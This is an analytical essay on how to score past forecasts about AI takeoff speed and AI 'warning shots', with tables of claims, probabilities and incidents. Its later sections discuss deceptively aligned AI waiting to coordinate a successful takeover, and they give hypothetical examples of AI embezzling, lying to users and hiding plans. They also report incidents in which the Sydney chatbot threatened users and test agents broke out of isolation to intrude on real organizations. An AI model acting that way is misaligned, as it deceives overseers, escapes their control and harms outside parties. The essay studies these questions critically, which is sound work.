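The organizers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because only some of the resolved questions were about AI and the outcomes of those are strongly dependent on one another. The next large group of questions is due in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that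 AGI exists, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 9%. On that question, the experts will score 3.2 bits better than the superforecasters if he has and 0.12 bits worse if he hasn't.

### What can be scored early

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, calls for tournaments that hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while they look for ways to advance long-term debates. For takeoff, one way to do this is to score forecasts of intermediate events that both sides have named and assigned probabilities to in advance. The tournament's results are a reason to choose these events carefully. Questions about mathematics test scores resolve quickly, but rapid progress on those tests is compatible with both slow and fast takeoff, so it does little to distinguish them. It is better to use questions on which the two views disagree now, such as whether AI revenue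 will pass a given level before AI can do most research.

Rates can also be scored earlier than end points, and the *AI 2027* team checked the timeline in its 2025 scenario this way. Suppose A and B agree on a definition of a minor AI incident, and A expects six a year while B expects three. Over four years, A expects 24 and B expects 12. If incidents occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and A's lead over B is one bit per incident minus about 17.3 bits. A is ahead if there are 18 or more incidents, and 20 would give A a lead of about 2.7 bits. If A is right about the rate, the average lead is 6.7 bits. Scoring only the single accident over the same four years would give A an average lead of about 0.2 bits, even if A's forecast of it was correct.

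A count like this is easy to distort. One faulty model might cause a dozen incidents, which should count as one. The number of reports may also rise because more people use AI or more journalists are looking, so A and B should agree beforehand on where the reports will come from and whether to count incidents per year or per user. They also have to say what the minor incidents imply about the accident. Otherwise, if A wins on the count, B could reply that minor incidents were never a sign of worse to come.

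## Which claims made before 2023 were precise enough to check

Of the fourteen claims below, nine are from Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Three are his claims from a written conversation in September 2021, in which he, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, argued about how to forecast AI progress. The last two are from the 2022 strategy argument about which alignment problems industry would fix on its own.

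Choosing claims in 2026 is open to hindsight bias. People still read Christiano's essay partly because it contains an unusually precise claim, so a list built around it probably makes slow-takeoff writing look more precise than it was. Twelve of the fourteen claims also come from one person, and most rest on the same assumption, that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first and matters almost as much. A fuller audit would choose the documents before the claims and include Richard Ngo, Ben Garfinkel and Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about AI risk in those years, and the interviews AI Impacts held in 2019.

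| Author and date | Claim | What a scorer would look for | Deadline | Probability | Condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | World output will double over some 4 years before it doubles over 1 | Both doublings in output statistics | None | 70% | None | Scorable later |
| Christiano, 2018 | It will double over 8 years before it doubles over 2 | The same, over longer periods | None | None | None | Scorable later |
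| Christiano, 2018 | AI that brings 50% growth will come years before AI that brings 100% | Two growth rates that AI caused | None | None | None | After interpretation |
| Christiano, 2018 | Weaker AI will radically transform the world before AGI | A "radical" change | Before AGI | None | None | After interpretation |
| Christiano, 2018 | Incredibly powerful AI will arrive when crazy things are already happening | Unclear | Before that AI | None | None | Not scorable |
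| Christiano, 2018 | It will be quite obvious that AI will transform the world | Opinion surveys, perhaps | Well before any catastrophe | None | Slow takeoff | After interpretation |
| Christiano, 2018 | There will be some time to experiment with approaches to safety | Unclear | None | None | Slow takeoff | Not scorable |
| Christiano, 2018 | Policymakers will have time to understand AI and respond | Government action, or the chance to act | None | None | Slow takeoff | After interpretation |
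| Christiano, 2018 | All this will take only a few years | A start and an end | None | None | Slow takeoff | After interpretation |
| Christiano, 2021 | AI will develop like computers, aeroplanes and most other technologies | Unclear | None | None | None | Not scorable |
| Christiano, 2021 | AI will get continuously better at AI research without human input | A series of test results | None | None | None | After interpretation |
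| Christiano, 2021 | AI research by AI won't go from far slower than people to runaway progress within a year | Two measured speeds | None | None | None | After interpretation |
| Alignment researchers, 2022 | Industry will assign many people to fix alignment faults in its products | Staff numbers | None | None | Slow takeoff | After interpretation |
| Alignment researchers, 2022 | Companies will use one AI to help evaluate another without being prompted | Company papers | None | None | Slow takeoff | After interpretation |

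None of the fourteen claims has a calendar deadline. One has a numerical probability, and two have a test that different people would apply in the same way. Nobody can grade any of the claims today as written. Some claims without a numerical probability use words such as "probably", which readers could turn into numbers. In 2020 a few people estimated the probability of a warning shot, but their estimates depend heavily on what counts as one.

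Deciding whether a claim is scorable "after interpretation" or "not scorable" takes judgment. A scorer can replace "many people" with a staff number and still test roughly what the author meant. But any amount of time would satisfy "some time to experiment", and a claim that AI will develop like other technologies is bound to hold because technologies have developed in so many ways.

Four of Christiano's strategic claims are hard to check, partly because their wording is vague but mainly because they apply only if takeoff is slow. He defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period, and nobody will know for years whether that happens. Strictly, then, no event from 2023 to 2026 can confirm or refute the claims. Anyone who wants to score them earlier has to use a looser condition and should say that it isn't Christiano's.

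### The doubling test

World output is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes growth of 100%. Output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling has happened, so the claim can't be judged right or wrong yet. The companion version uses an eight-year doubling and then a two-year one, which take growth of about 9% and 41% a year. Neither of those has happened either.

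One early reader thought Christiano's claim was true by definition. If output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years that end on the same day, as long as it didn't shrink over the first three. The claim can be false only if the four-year period must end before the one-year period starts. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) uses this reading, and it is clearly the one Christiano intended.

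Two invented paths show what the test can and can't detect. To keep the arithmetic simple, they use calendar years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Growth over years 1 to 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 160% | 3.3 times | Slow |
| Path B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 40% | 150% | 1.6 times | Fast |

Path B counts as fast, although 40% growth in the world economy in a single year would be major news worldwide. Governments would have a year or two of obvious warning on path B, and perhaps four years on path A. Any precise test has to draw a line somewhere in this range of possibilities.

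Christiano's other claim about growth is less precise. He wrote that the gap between AI that brings 50% growth and AI that brings 100% growth would be "years rather than months or decades". On path A, growth first passes 50% in year 4 and 100% in year 5, a gap of about one year. Path A therefore passes the doubling test but arguably fails this claim, even though both come from the same essay and express the same view. A scorer also has to decide whether the claim concerns growth that actually happens or growth that an AI system could bring if widely used, since the two could be many years apart.

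The doubling test needs written rules for several cases it doesn't cover. If output doubles over four years and growth then levels off at 30%, the one-year doubling never happens. Most people would call that a slow takeoff, but someone who reads the claim as requiring both doublings would not. If growth stays at 3% for a century, the claim never resolves.

### What forecasters made of it

The definition became popular enough for forecasting sites to adopt it. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) opened a month after the essay and is scheduled to resolve in 2050, whereas the original claim had no deadline. In April 2025, the 221 people forecasting it gave a 57% chance that a four-year doubling would come first. In 2025, 45 people forecasting Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) gave a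 61% chance that the eight-year doubling would come first.

*Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asks only whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and in 2025 its 92 forecasters gave that 43%. If everyone counted only doublings before 2050, the 57% on the 2018 question couldn't be higher than this 43%, because a four-year doubling has to happen in order to happen first. The forecasters may have been different people. Or those who answered the 2018 question may have treated it as void if neither doubling happens, in which case 57% is the probability that takeoff is slow given that one happens. A scorer who took the 57% as an unconditional forecast would then overstate the crowd's confidence in slow takeoff.

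Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) concerns the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous peak. In a 2025 copy, the median was about four years, but the middle half of the forecast ran from about two years on one side of AGI to nearly fifteen on the other. Forecasters were still unsure which would come first, which is what the slow and fast views disagree about.

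The claim has a little historical support. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote the check for AI Impacts, looked through historical estimates of world output for times when it doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though the records for that period are sparse. So the pattern Christiano relies on has held for about 5,000 years, but growth hardly changed for most of that time, which makes those centuries weak evidence about a technology that might transform the economy. The acceleration from farming seems to have broken the pattern and the industrial one kept to it, so these two cases don't provide much of a base rate.

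### Why short timelines make the claim harder to satisfy

Eight quiet years are little evidence about a claim without a date unless we combine the claim with a view about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo made this point in a comment on the 2021 debate. He wrote that if AGI came in 2030, Christiano's view implied that the economy should double in 2029, after already doubling over 2025 to 2028, and that growth should probably have been accelerating at the time of the comment. He added that Christiano had said in conversation that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff, and asked to be corrected if he had this wrong.

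If the first one-year doubling starts in January 2030, the claim requires output to double over a four-year period that ends before then. The latest such period is 2026 to 2029. If output grows by 3% in 2026, it has to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years to double in time. If the one-year doubling starts in January 2029 instead, the latest period is 2025 to 2028. With 3% growth in both 2025 and 2026, output has to grow by about 37% in each of 2027 and 2028. Growth that fast is possible only if AI has an enormous effect on the economy almost immediately.

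Each year of ordinary growth counts against the claim only if AGI is near. Kokotajlo and Christiano agreed that slow takeoff and short timelines were in tension. According to Kokotajlo, this mostly led Christiano to doubt short timelines and Kokotajlo to doubt slow takeoff. Someone who later concludes that AGI is a few years away therefore has to lower their probability of a slow takeoff under this definition, even if AI progress has been perfectly smooth.

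### Yudkowsky's objection

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to the essay by accepting its doubling test and predicting the opposite result. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling.

He gave several reasons. One was that a technology's forerunners needn't have effects in proportion to their quality. He suggested that no earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions. Another was that some abilities matter only when they are complete. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect people to catch it, so it would behave well and wait until it could hide everything before acting. His third reason was that GDP combines many separate activities, each with its own bottleneck, so improving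 one of them barely changes the total. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if bureaucracy still takes months. He therefore expected output to stay on trend until an AI could bypass the human economy altogether.

Christiano replied that almost no technology has developed this way. New inventions usually start out too weak to matter much, and by the time they are important, an industry of many people is improving them fairly predictably. He thought nuclear weapons came closest to an exception, but that even they fell well short of what Yudkowsky expected from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he estimated that it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more dollars before the bomb significantly improved destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky answered that he could as easily cite the Wright brothers' first aeroplane,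 and that AGI was worth worrying about because he expected it to be different.

The third reason is the strongest as a forecast, but it also limits what a scorer can learn. If GDP is as slow to change as Yudkowsky thinks, gradual and sudden AI progress would produce similar output figures for a long time, and the test might return "fast" more because of regulation than because of AI. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that, in a world with open borders and looser rules on housing and medicine, output would double before AGI had much impact, though maybe not within four years. His forecast for the real world is therefore partly a forecast about regulation.

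### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo thought world output was the wrong thing to measure. He argued in an essay that what matters for strategy is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. If that point can come before growth speeds up, people can't use growth figures to judge how much time is left.

Kokotajlo listed many ways AI could become dangerous before it speeds up economic growth. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, and it requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Influencing a government might take only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Countries in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do about AI.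 None of these scenarios has to be likely for his argument to hold, because he claimed only that the link between growth and danger is loose.

Kokotajlo also noted that European powers already ruled most of the Americas and parts of Asia by 1700, yet world output at that date still seems to follow its old trend on a chart going back to antiquity. One commenter challenged this by looking at single countries. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was already fast by earlier standards, then by 0.39% a year to 1700 and 0.76% a year to 1820. On those figures, an attentive observer in 1700 would have noticed that something was happening. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries was a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought, but he kept his main conclusion.

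This objection is about whether the score would be useful, and it doesn't make Christiano's claim any harder to score. A scorer could find in 2040 that takeoff was slow by the doubling test and still learn nothing about whether governments had time, because the decisive events might have come before growth picked up.

### How gradual progress could fail the test

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* treats the AI-driven part of the economy separately. That part can grow very quickly yet barely show in the total until shortly before it dominates. A reply under the post works through the simplest version of this scenario. Christiano evidently wrote the reply, since it refers to the probability he gave when writing his own essay.

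Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output stays fixed at 1 and AI output grows by the same factor every year.

| AI output each year | First one-year doubling starts when AI output is | Growth of the total over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Never | Not applicable | Four-year doubling only |
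| Triples | 1 | From 1.01 to 2, or 1.98 times | On the line |
| Quadruples | 0.5 | From 1.00 to 1.5, or 1.5 times | Fast |

In the middle row, AI output rises from 1 to 3 during the year and total output from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1, so the total slightly less than doubled over those four years. Any ordinary growth in the human part makes that a full doubling, and takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, takeoff clearly doesn't count as slow, however smooth the curve. In this model, the result depends entirely on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of about three each year.

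Christiano guessed that AI output was then growing faster than that, but expected several things to slow it down. People and AI systems probably complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. The supply of chips and experiments grows more slowly than the number of AI workers. Investment can't keep rising at recent rates once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. But AI systems might devote a much larger share of their work to AI research than people do, so progress could speed up once AI equals millions of workers, long before it equals billions.

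After weighing these considerations, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff on the doubling test from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He said most of that probability was now for cases near the test's threshold, and he put the probability of the sudden jumps that Yudkowsky's side had described below 10%.

In the same reply he suggested that a more charitable reading of his claim would use the value that alien accountants might put on the Earth's assets, including future earnings. He thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by that measure. He seems to have changed the measure after the fact, though he still gave a forecast for the old one. Scorers should use the published output figures, because that is how readers in 2018 would have understood "world output".

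Those figures can also hide enormous differences in what AI can do. Suppose statisticians value output with a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper. The whole basket now costs 55% of what it did, so the same resources buy about 1.8 times as much. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, they still buy only about 2 times as much, because the other half accounts for nearly all the cost.

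The choice of definition affects how to interpret years with weak economic effects. *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether such effects are evidence for a sudden takeoff. One commenter thought they should instead move people from expecting a slow takeoff with economic consequences to expecting a slow takeoff without them. Another couldn't see how a slow takeoff could happen without economic consequences. Under Christiano's definition, the second commenter is right, because a takeoff without economic effects isn't slow. Under the broader definition, in which very capable but weaker systems are in wide use for years, the first may be right.

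### The 70% and the 30%

The best-known numbers from this dispute are in the comments on the 2021 debate. One reader summarized Christiano as giving 70% to a soft (slow) takeoff and 30% to a hard (fast) one, and Kokotajlo as giving the reverse, then asked where Yudkowsky stood.

The two pairs use different definitions of takeoff speed, so they aren't opposite forecasts of one event. Kokotajlo added a note that he had been using the intuitive meaning, and that on the doubling test he would put fast takeoff at about 85%. Christiano's 70% seems to refer to the doubling test, since he later said he had given fast takeoff 30% by that definition. A scorer who used the summary would therefore put Kokotajlo's probability of slow takeoff on the doubling test at 30%, when his note implies about 15%.

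Rob Bensinger, answering for Yudkowsky, thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of the four-year doubling coming first at "far less than 30%", because so many things have to go right. The technology has to be capable enough without leading to superintelligence within four years, people have to use it for large economic gains and not just for research, and regulators have to let them. Yudkowsky apparently replied "Affirmed". The reader then guessed 5% for soft takeoff, 80% for hard and 15% for something else, but those numbers shouldn't count as Yudkowsky's forecast.

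Long lists of requirements can make almost any future look unlikely. The steps in this list aren't independent, since a technology able to double the economy would attract many people eager to try. A fast takeoff also has requirements of its own. But Yudkowsky's agreement puts an upper limit on his probability, which is enough for a partial score.

| Opponent's probability of a four-year doubling first | If it comes first | If it doesn't |
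|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 30% (the summary) | Christiano gains 1.2 bits | Kokotajlo gains 1.2 bits |
| Kokotajlo, 15% (his correction) | Christiano gains 2.2 bits | Kokotajlo gains 1.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky, below 30% | Christiano gains more than 1.2 bits | Yudkowsky gains 1.2 to 1.7 bits |

The table uses Christiano's original 70%. Misreading the definition behind Kokotajlo's number would lower Christiano's score by a full bit if he turned out to be right, which is more than most gaps between forecasters in the earlier examples. Kokotajlo prevented this misreading by adding two sentences to a comment before the outcome was known.

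### Whether fast-takeoff claims did any better

The same debate contains at least five claims from the fast side.

- Yudkowsky predicted that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling.
- Kokotajlo put fast takeoff by the doubling test at about 85%.
- Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody dies.
- He expected the AI systems that come just before the dangerous one to look like forerunners in hindsight and yet to change very little.
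- He expected governments to respond to alarming AI much as they responded to Covid, in their own slow way and without considering the policies that worried people would want.

Two of the five fast-takeoff claims have a clear test, one has a number, and none has a date. That is slightly better than the fourteen slow-takeoff claims, but both testable claims use Christiano's definition. The claim about forerunners is especially hard to disprove. Yudkowsky said he could guarantee that people would look back and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed the final one, so finding them wouldn't be evidence against either side. Only their impact could count against his claim, and he didn't say how much impact would be too much.

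During the debate, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any short-term predictions about AI being different from other technologies, and wished for at least one that would come due before the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought the request unfair, and compared it to asking what human intelligence would do to the climate when the most advanced humans were *Homo erectus*. His objection has some merit, because a theory about what happens above some threshold of ability may be correct and still predict nothing unusual below it. But then events below the threshold can't count in its favor either. The two later agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, which had a set date.

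Yudkowsky and Christiano had already tried to settle a past case without a written forecast, and failed. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, should have surprised anyone with Christiano's views. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, a stone being the unit of head start given to weaker players. He first estimated that DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, was about five years ahead of that trend, then raised the figure during the same exchange to seven to nine years, and finally to ten. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had gone back and found a measure that made the past look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he had posted dated from 2014. He was right about the date, but no one had written down beforehand how many years ahead of trend would count as a surprise,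 so ten years could be either strong evidence against his view or a tolerable exception to it.

A more useful suggestion appears in a comment that is probably also Christiano's. According to the comment, the fast view can be right only if AI systems short of AGI have less than about $10 trillion of economic impact, roughly a tenth of world output. The fast view should lose credibility somewhere on the way to that figure, and its supporters ought to say where. If they say it would lose credibility only between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, growth to $500 billion would not count against it. A scorer could ask both sides for a probability at each level and check those forecasts before the speed of takeoff is known.

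The doubling test can confirm the slow view more easily than the fast view. If output doubled over four years before it doubled in one, published economic figures would show that the slow view was right. The fast view would win only if output doubled in a year without a four-year doubling first or, in Yudkowsky's version, once nobody was left to check. Until then, years without either doubling would be hardly any evidence for the fast view, because Christiano's claim has no date.

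## Scoring the claim that there will be warning shots

How well forecasts of warning shots have done depends on what counts as a warning shot, and people who use the term have never agreed on that. Apart from that, the claim that there will be warning shots should be easier to settle than the doubling test, because it concerns single events that newspapers would report. In late 2020 an alignment researcher gave probabilities for warning shots at four levels of severity, and since then AI systems have threatened users and broken into companies.

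### What counts as a warning shot

In March 2020 Kokotajlo asked users of an alignment forum which warning shots were most plausible. He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. When someone suggested a well-written book, he said he meant something that would persuade more than half of the people who were then sceptical. He thought this would take something close to an attempt to take over the world.

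A reply that appears to be Christiano's called this a high bar. By that standard, COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics, and perhaps no future event would count for any existential risk. By a more normal standard, the reply predicted plenty of warning shots. AI employees would embezzle funds, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. These events would make it clear to most people that there was a serious problem. Kokotajlo accepted that smaller events might persuade a tenth of the sceptics, and that a series of them was more likely to work than one big shock.

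Later that year Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Under his definition, a warning shot for a problem X occurs when a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm because of X. Finding deception while testing a model in the lab isn't a warning shot for deception. Hubinger compared this to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

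A participant in the same discussion, apparently Kokotajlo again, had been assuming that an event would count as a warning shot only if somebody died or lost millions of dollars. He expected plenty of evidence that AI is dangerous, and thought the point of a warning shot was to convince the people whom that evidence hadn't moved. His opponent, apparently the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, had a much looser standard. Shah argued that politicians respond to a consensus among experts, and that a fault a developer catches during training could create one. He therefore counted a well-known case from OpenAI in which a program learning to play a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles and never finished the race. Kokotajlo moved some way towards this view, mostly because Shah talked to more AI experts than he did.

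At the other extreme, the Effective Altruism Forum wiki defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes. It calls anything smaller that raises concern, including a persuasive book, a "warning sign", though it notes that people use the two terms as synonyms. The wiki's definition is the hardest to score because nobody can observe whether a catastrophe reduced existential risk.

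In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern objects to the concept of a warning shot. He argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. The same near miss can alarm one person and persuade another, because nothing bad happened, that the danger was exaggerated. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern adds that a warning shot by definition does no serious harm. If soldiers at a checkpoint kill a driver, for example, nobody calls the fatal shot a warning shot.

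If a faulty AI system killed ten people, the event would count as a warning shot under Hubinger's definition and Kokotajlo's stricter standard. Gwern would call it a disaster instead, and it would be too small to count under the wiki's definition. So two forecasters who both give "a warning shot" an 80% chance may be using definitions so different that no event could meet both.

### Why Hubinger expected no warning of deception

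Hubinger gave his definition in a discussion of whether the AI systems in use during takeoff would be similar to one another. He expected they would be. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies. Most other organizations would find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own system, and those that did compete would copy a method that had already worked. Early systems would also help build later ones. Hubinger therefore thought that either all the systems in use would be roughly aligned or none would.

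Suppose the first advanced system is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only until it can safely pursue other aims, and that training doesn't reveal this. The systems in use would then share this flaw and could coordinate easily. None would have to act early for fear that a rival with different aims would replace it. They could all wait until a joint attempt would succeed, so people would see no failed attempt beforehand.

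Hubinger thought it quite plausible that takeoff would be slow and continuous and that AI systems would still be much alike. The claim about warning shots therefore doesn't follow from slow takeoff alone, and scoring it also means scoring an assumption about how varied AI systems will be.

Shah agreed that the underlying algorithms would be similar but expected developers to adapt them to different tasks with different data, which he thought would affect their alignment. He also pointed out that humans are very similar to one another, yet some of them deceive others and get caught. He listed five ways in which people might get a warning of deception:

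1. A system too incompetent to be called aligned or misaligned does something bad, and this makes it clear that a more capable one would deceive people.
2. A misaligned system tries to deceive people and fails through incompetence.
3. A competent misaligned system is about to be replaced, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
4. A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned.
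5. Another AI system demonstrates it.

Shah thought similarity between systems made only the fifth less likely, while Hubinger thought it also made the second and third less likely. Hubinger didn't count the first and fourth as warning shots for deception, because the first involves no deceptive model and in the fourth people catch the model before it does harm. So if a developer finds and reports a deceptive model during training, Shah's forecast has succeeded, but Hubinger's expectation that there will be no warning shot could still be right. Both noticed this during the exchange and attributed part of their disagreement to how they used the term "warning shot".

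Some disagreement remained. Kokotajlo defended Hubinger by distinguishing three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is strong enough to take over. If an AI system can deceive people and judge its own strength before it can take over, its first attempt will probably succeed, even if every ability improves smoothly. He compared this to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they have the numbers to win. Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future. He was thinking of smaller deceptions, such as an AI system that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money.

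The mutiny argument is sound for plans that would be punished severely, but it gives little reason to expect that AIs will never commit minor offenses. Whether minor offenses would lead people to look for a planned takeover is a separate question.

### The probabilities Shah gave

After many rounds of this, Kokotajlo suggested that they draw up a scale of warning shots from minor to major and put numbers on it, which Shah did.

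| Level | Examples Shah gave | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little increase in caution | The boat race; a robot hand placed so that it only appeared to grasp a ball | Already happened |
| Minor, with some actual damage, mostly to reputation and trust | An assistant claims not to know how to use a scheduling tool because it prefers email | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to things the law punishes | A system embezzles from the company it runs; a system helps minors find shops selling drugs and alcohol | 90% |
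| Major, with lots of damage and huge news coverage | A system blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Strong | A system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Shah found his own examples of major events somewhat implausible, which he attributed to not knowing the best plan for something without scruples. He gave 20% mostly because he was reluctant to give an extreme number. That estimate excluded cases in which other AI systems stop the attempt, because he thought people would already have lost control by then.

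These forecasts are unusually good for the takeoff debate because they include numbers and concrete examples, and because Shah made them before most of the events that could test them. Each probability applies only if people haven't solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems capable of deliberately causing that level of damage are doing a significant amount of work. Shah added this condition because he thought there was some chance that people would solve the problem first, or that there had never been a problem. He also assumed that AI abilities would improve without a sudden jump.

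The forecast reasonably applies only if developers have not solved the problem. But if no warning shot arrives, somebody can always say that developers must have solved it, which would void the forecast. A scorer would therefore need evidence of a solution other than the absence of incidents, such as independent testers trying and failing to provoke the behavior.

Each level also has its own condition. Systems able to mislead a user about a scheduling tool have been doing a large amount of work for years, so the condition for the minor level has been met. No system now in use could take over the world, so the 20% doesn't apply yet. The conditions set when the forecast begins to apply but not how long a scorer should wait after that.

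Hubinger gave no numbers. He said that by default he expected no warning shot for deception, and that one in which a deployed model does harm while evading detection was more likely than a failed takeover. For illustration, his view might be read as a 25% chance of at least one such warning. If Shah's 90% for moderate events applied to the same event, Shah would outscore Hubinger by 1.8 bits if a warning occurred, and Hubinger would outscore Shah by 2.9 bits if none ever did. But Shah's levels include events with no deception, and Hubinger was talking about the first advanced system, which may not exist yet.

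### The incidents since

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it threatened to kill some users or report them to the police. It had no means of doing either, and the only harm was that it upset users and embarrassed Microsoft. According to Gwern, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive then in charge of Bing, treated the threats as a bug that could easily be patched. The public came to enjoy the threats. People set Sydney's words to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

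Sydney is close to the March 2020 reply's prediction of assistants that threaten and manipulate their users. The reply also predicted that such events would make most people see a serious problem. If Gwern is right about the reaction, that prediction did much worse.

The incidents of July 2026 were more serious. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with each other, although the test was meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored. The direct harm was the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

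On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations since April, during tests it had misconfigured. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Whether these break-ins count under Hubinger's definition depends on the word "deployed". The agents were taking tests, which suggests that they were not deployed, so the break-ins probably don't count as the definition is worded. But Hubinger excluded lab results because nobody outside the lab gets hurt, and here the victims were outside, so the break-ins would count under his reasoning. A scorer can defend either choice, but following the wording is safer, provided that the scorer applies it equally to incidents that would help the other side.

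In other cases, AI was following the instructions of people who meant harm. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 forum post that favors an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, describes several. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent carried out most of the operation by itself. In 2025 and 2026 attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and obtained large amounts of private data. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though when the post appeared nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. These might be warning shots for misuse, but hardly for misalignment, since the AI agents in Mexico did what the attackers wanted.

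The table applies four definitions to these cases and to the boat race. For Hubinger's definition, X is an AI system acting against its developer's intentions.

| Case | Evidence that could persuade experts, lab results included (Shah) | Deployed model causes obvious harm due to X (Hubinger) | Deaths or millions of dollars lost | Global catastrophe that raises concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes, a minor one | No | No | No |
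| Sydney, 2023 | Yes | Arguable, as the harm was slight | No | No |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Yes, for misuse | No, but yes if X is misuse | Depends on the costs counted | No |
| Minnesota water utilities, 2026 | Unclear until someone establishes AI's role | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Arguable, as it happened during a test | Depends on the costs counted | No |
| Anthropic's three organizations, 2026 | Yes | Arguable, for the same reason | Depends on the costs counted | No |

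Someone could say that warning shots have been arriving for a decade under the first definition, or that there hasn't been one under the last. Under the definitions in the middle columns, people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether an event counts. Cost is especially hard to judge, because an intrusion that destroys nothing can still occupy expensive engineers for weeks. The scorer has to decide beforehand whether to count their time.

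The same dispute continues over events that haven't happened yet. In early 2026 some forum users worried that AI agents would soon be able to copy themselves onto rented servers and pay their own bills. One thought that seeing agents do this would definitely be a warning shot. Another replied that it would be too abstract, and that the public and politicians would react only to many deaths or a lot of economic damage. The first was using something like Shah's definition and the second something like Kokotajlo's. Shah and Kokotajlo had argued about the definition five years earlier.

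### Scoring the four levels

On a loose reading of Shah's levels, an event counts if an AI system did something its developer didn't want and the harm was about as bad as in his examples. Sydney then meets the minor level and the July break-ins meet the moderate one, because the law would punish a person who did the same. On a strict reading, the system must be in ordinary use and must deliberately deceive somebody, as in most of his examples. None of the cases in the table clearly qualifies, since Sydney made its threats openly and the break-ins happened during tests.

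Shah's words favor the loose reading for the first two levels. He said he didn't automatically exclude lab settings, and his example of a system that helps minors buy drugs involves no deception. But he and Hubinger had been arguing about deception, which is closer to the strict reading. These few cases can show that an event happened, but a strict scorer would have to search for other incidents before marking any level as a failure.

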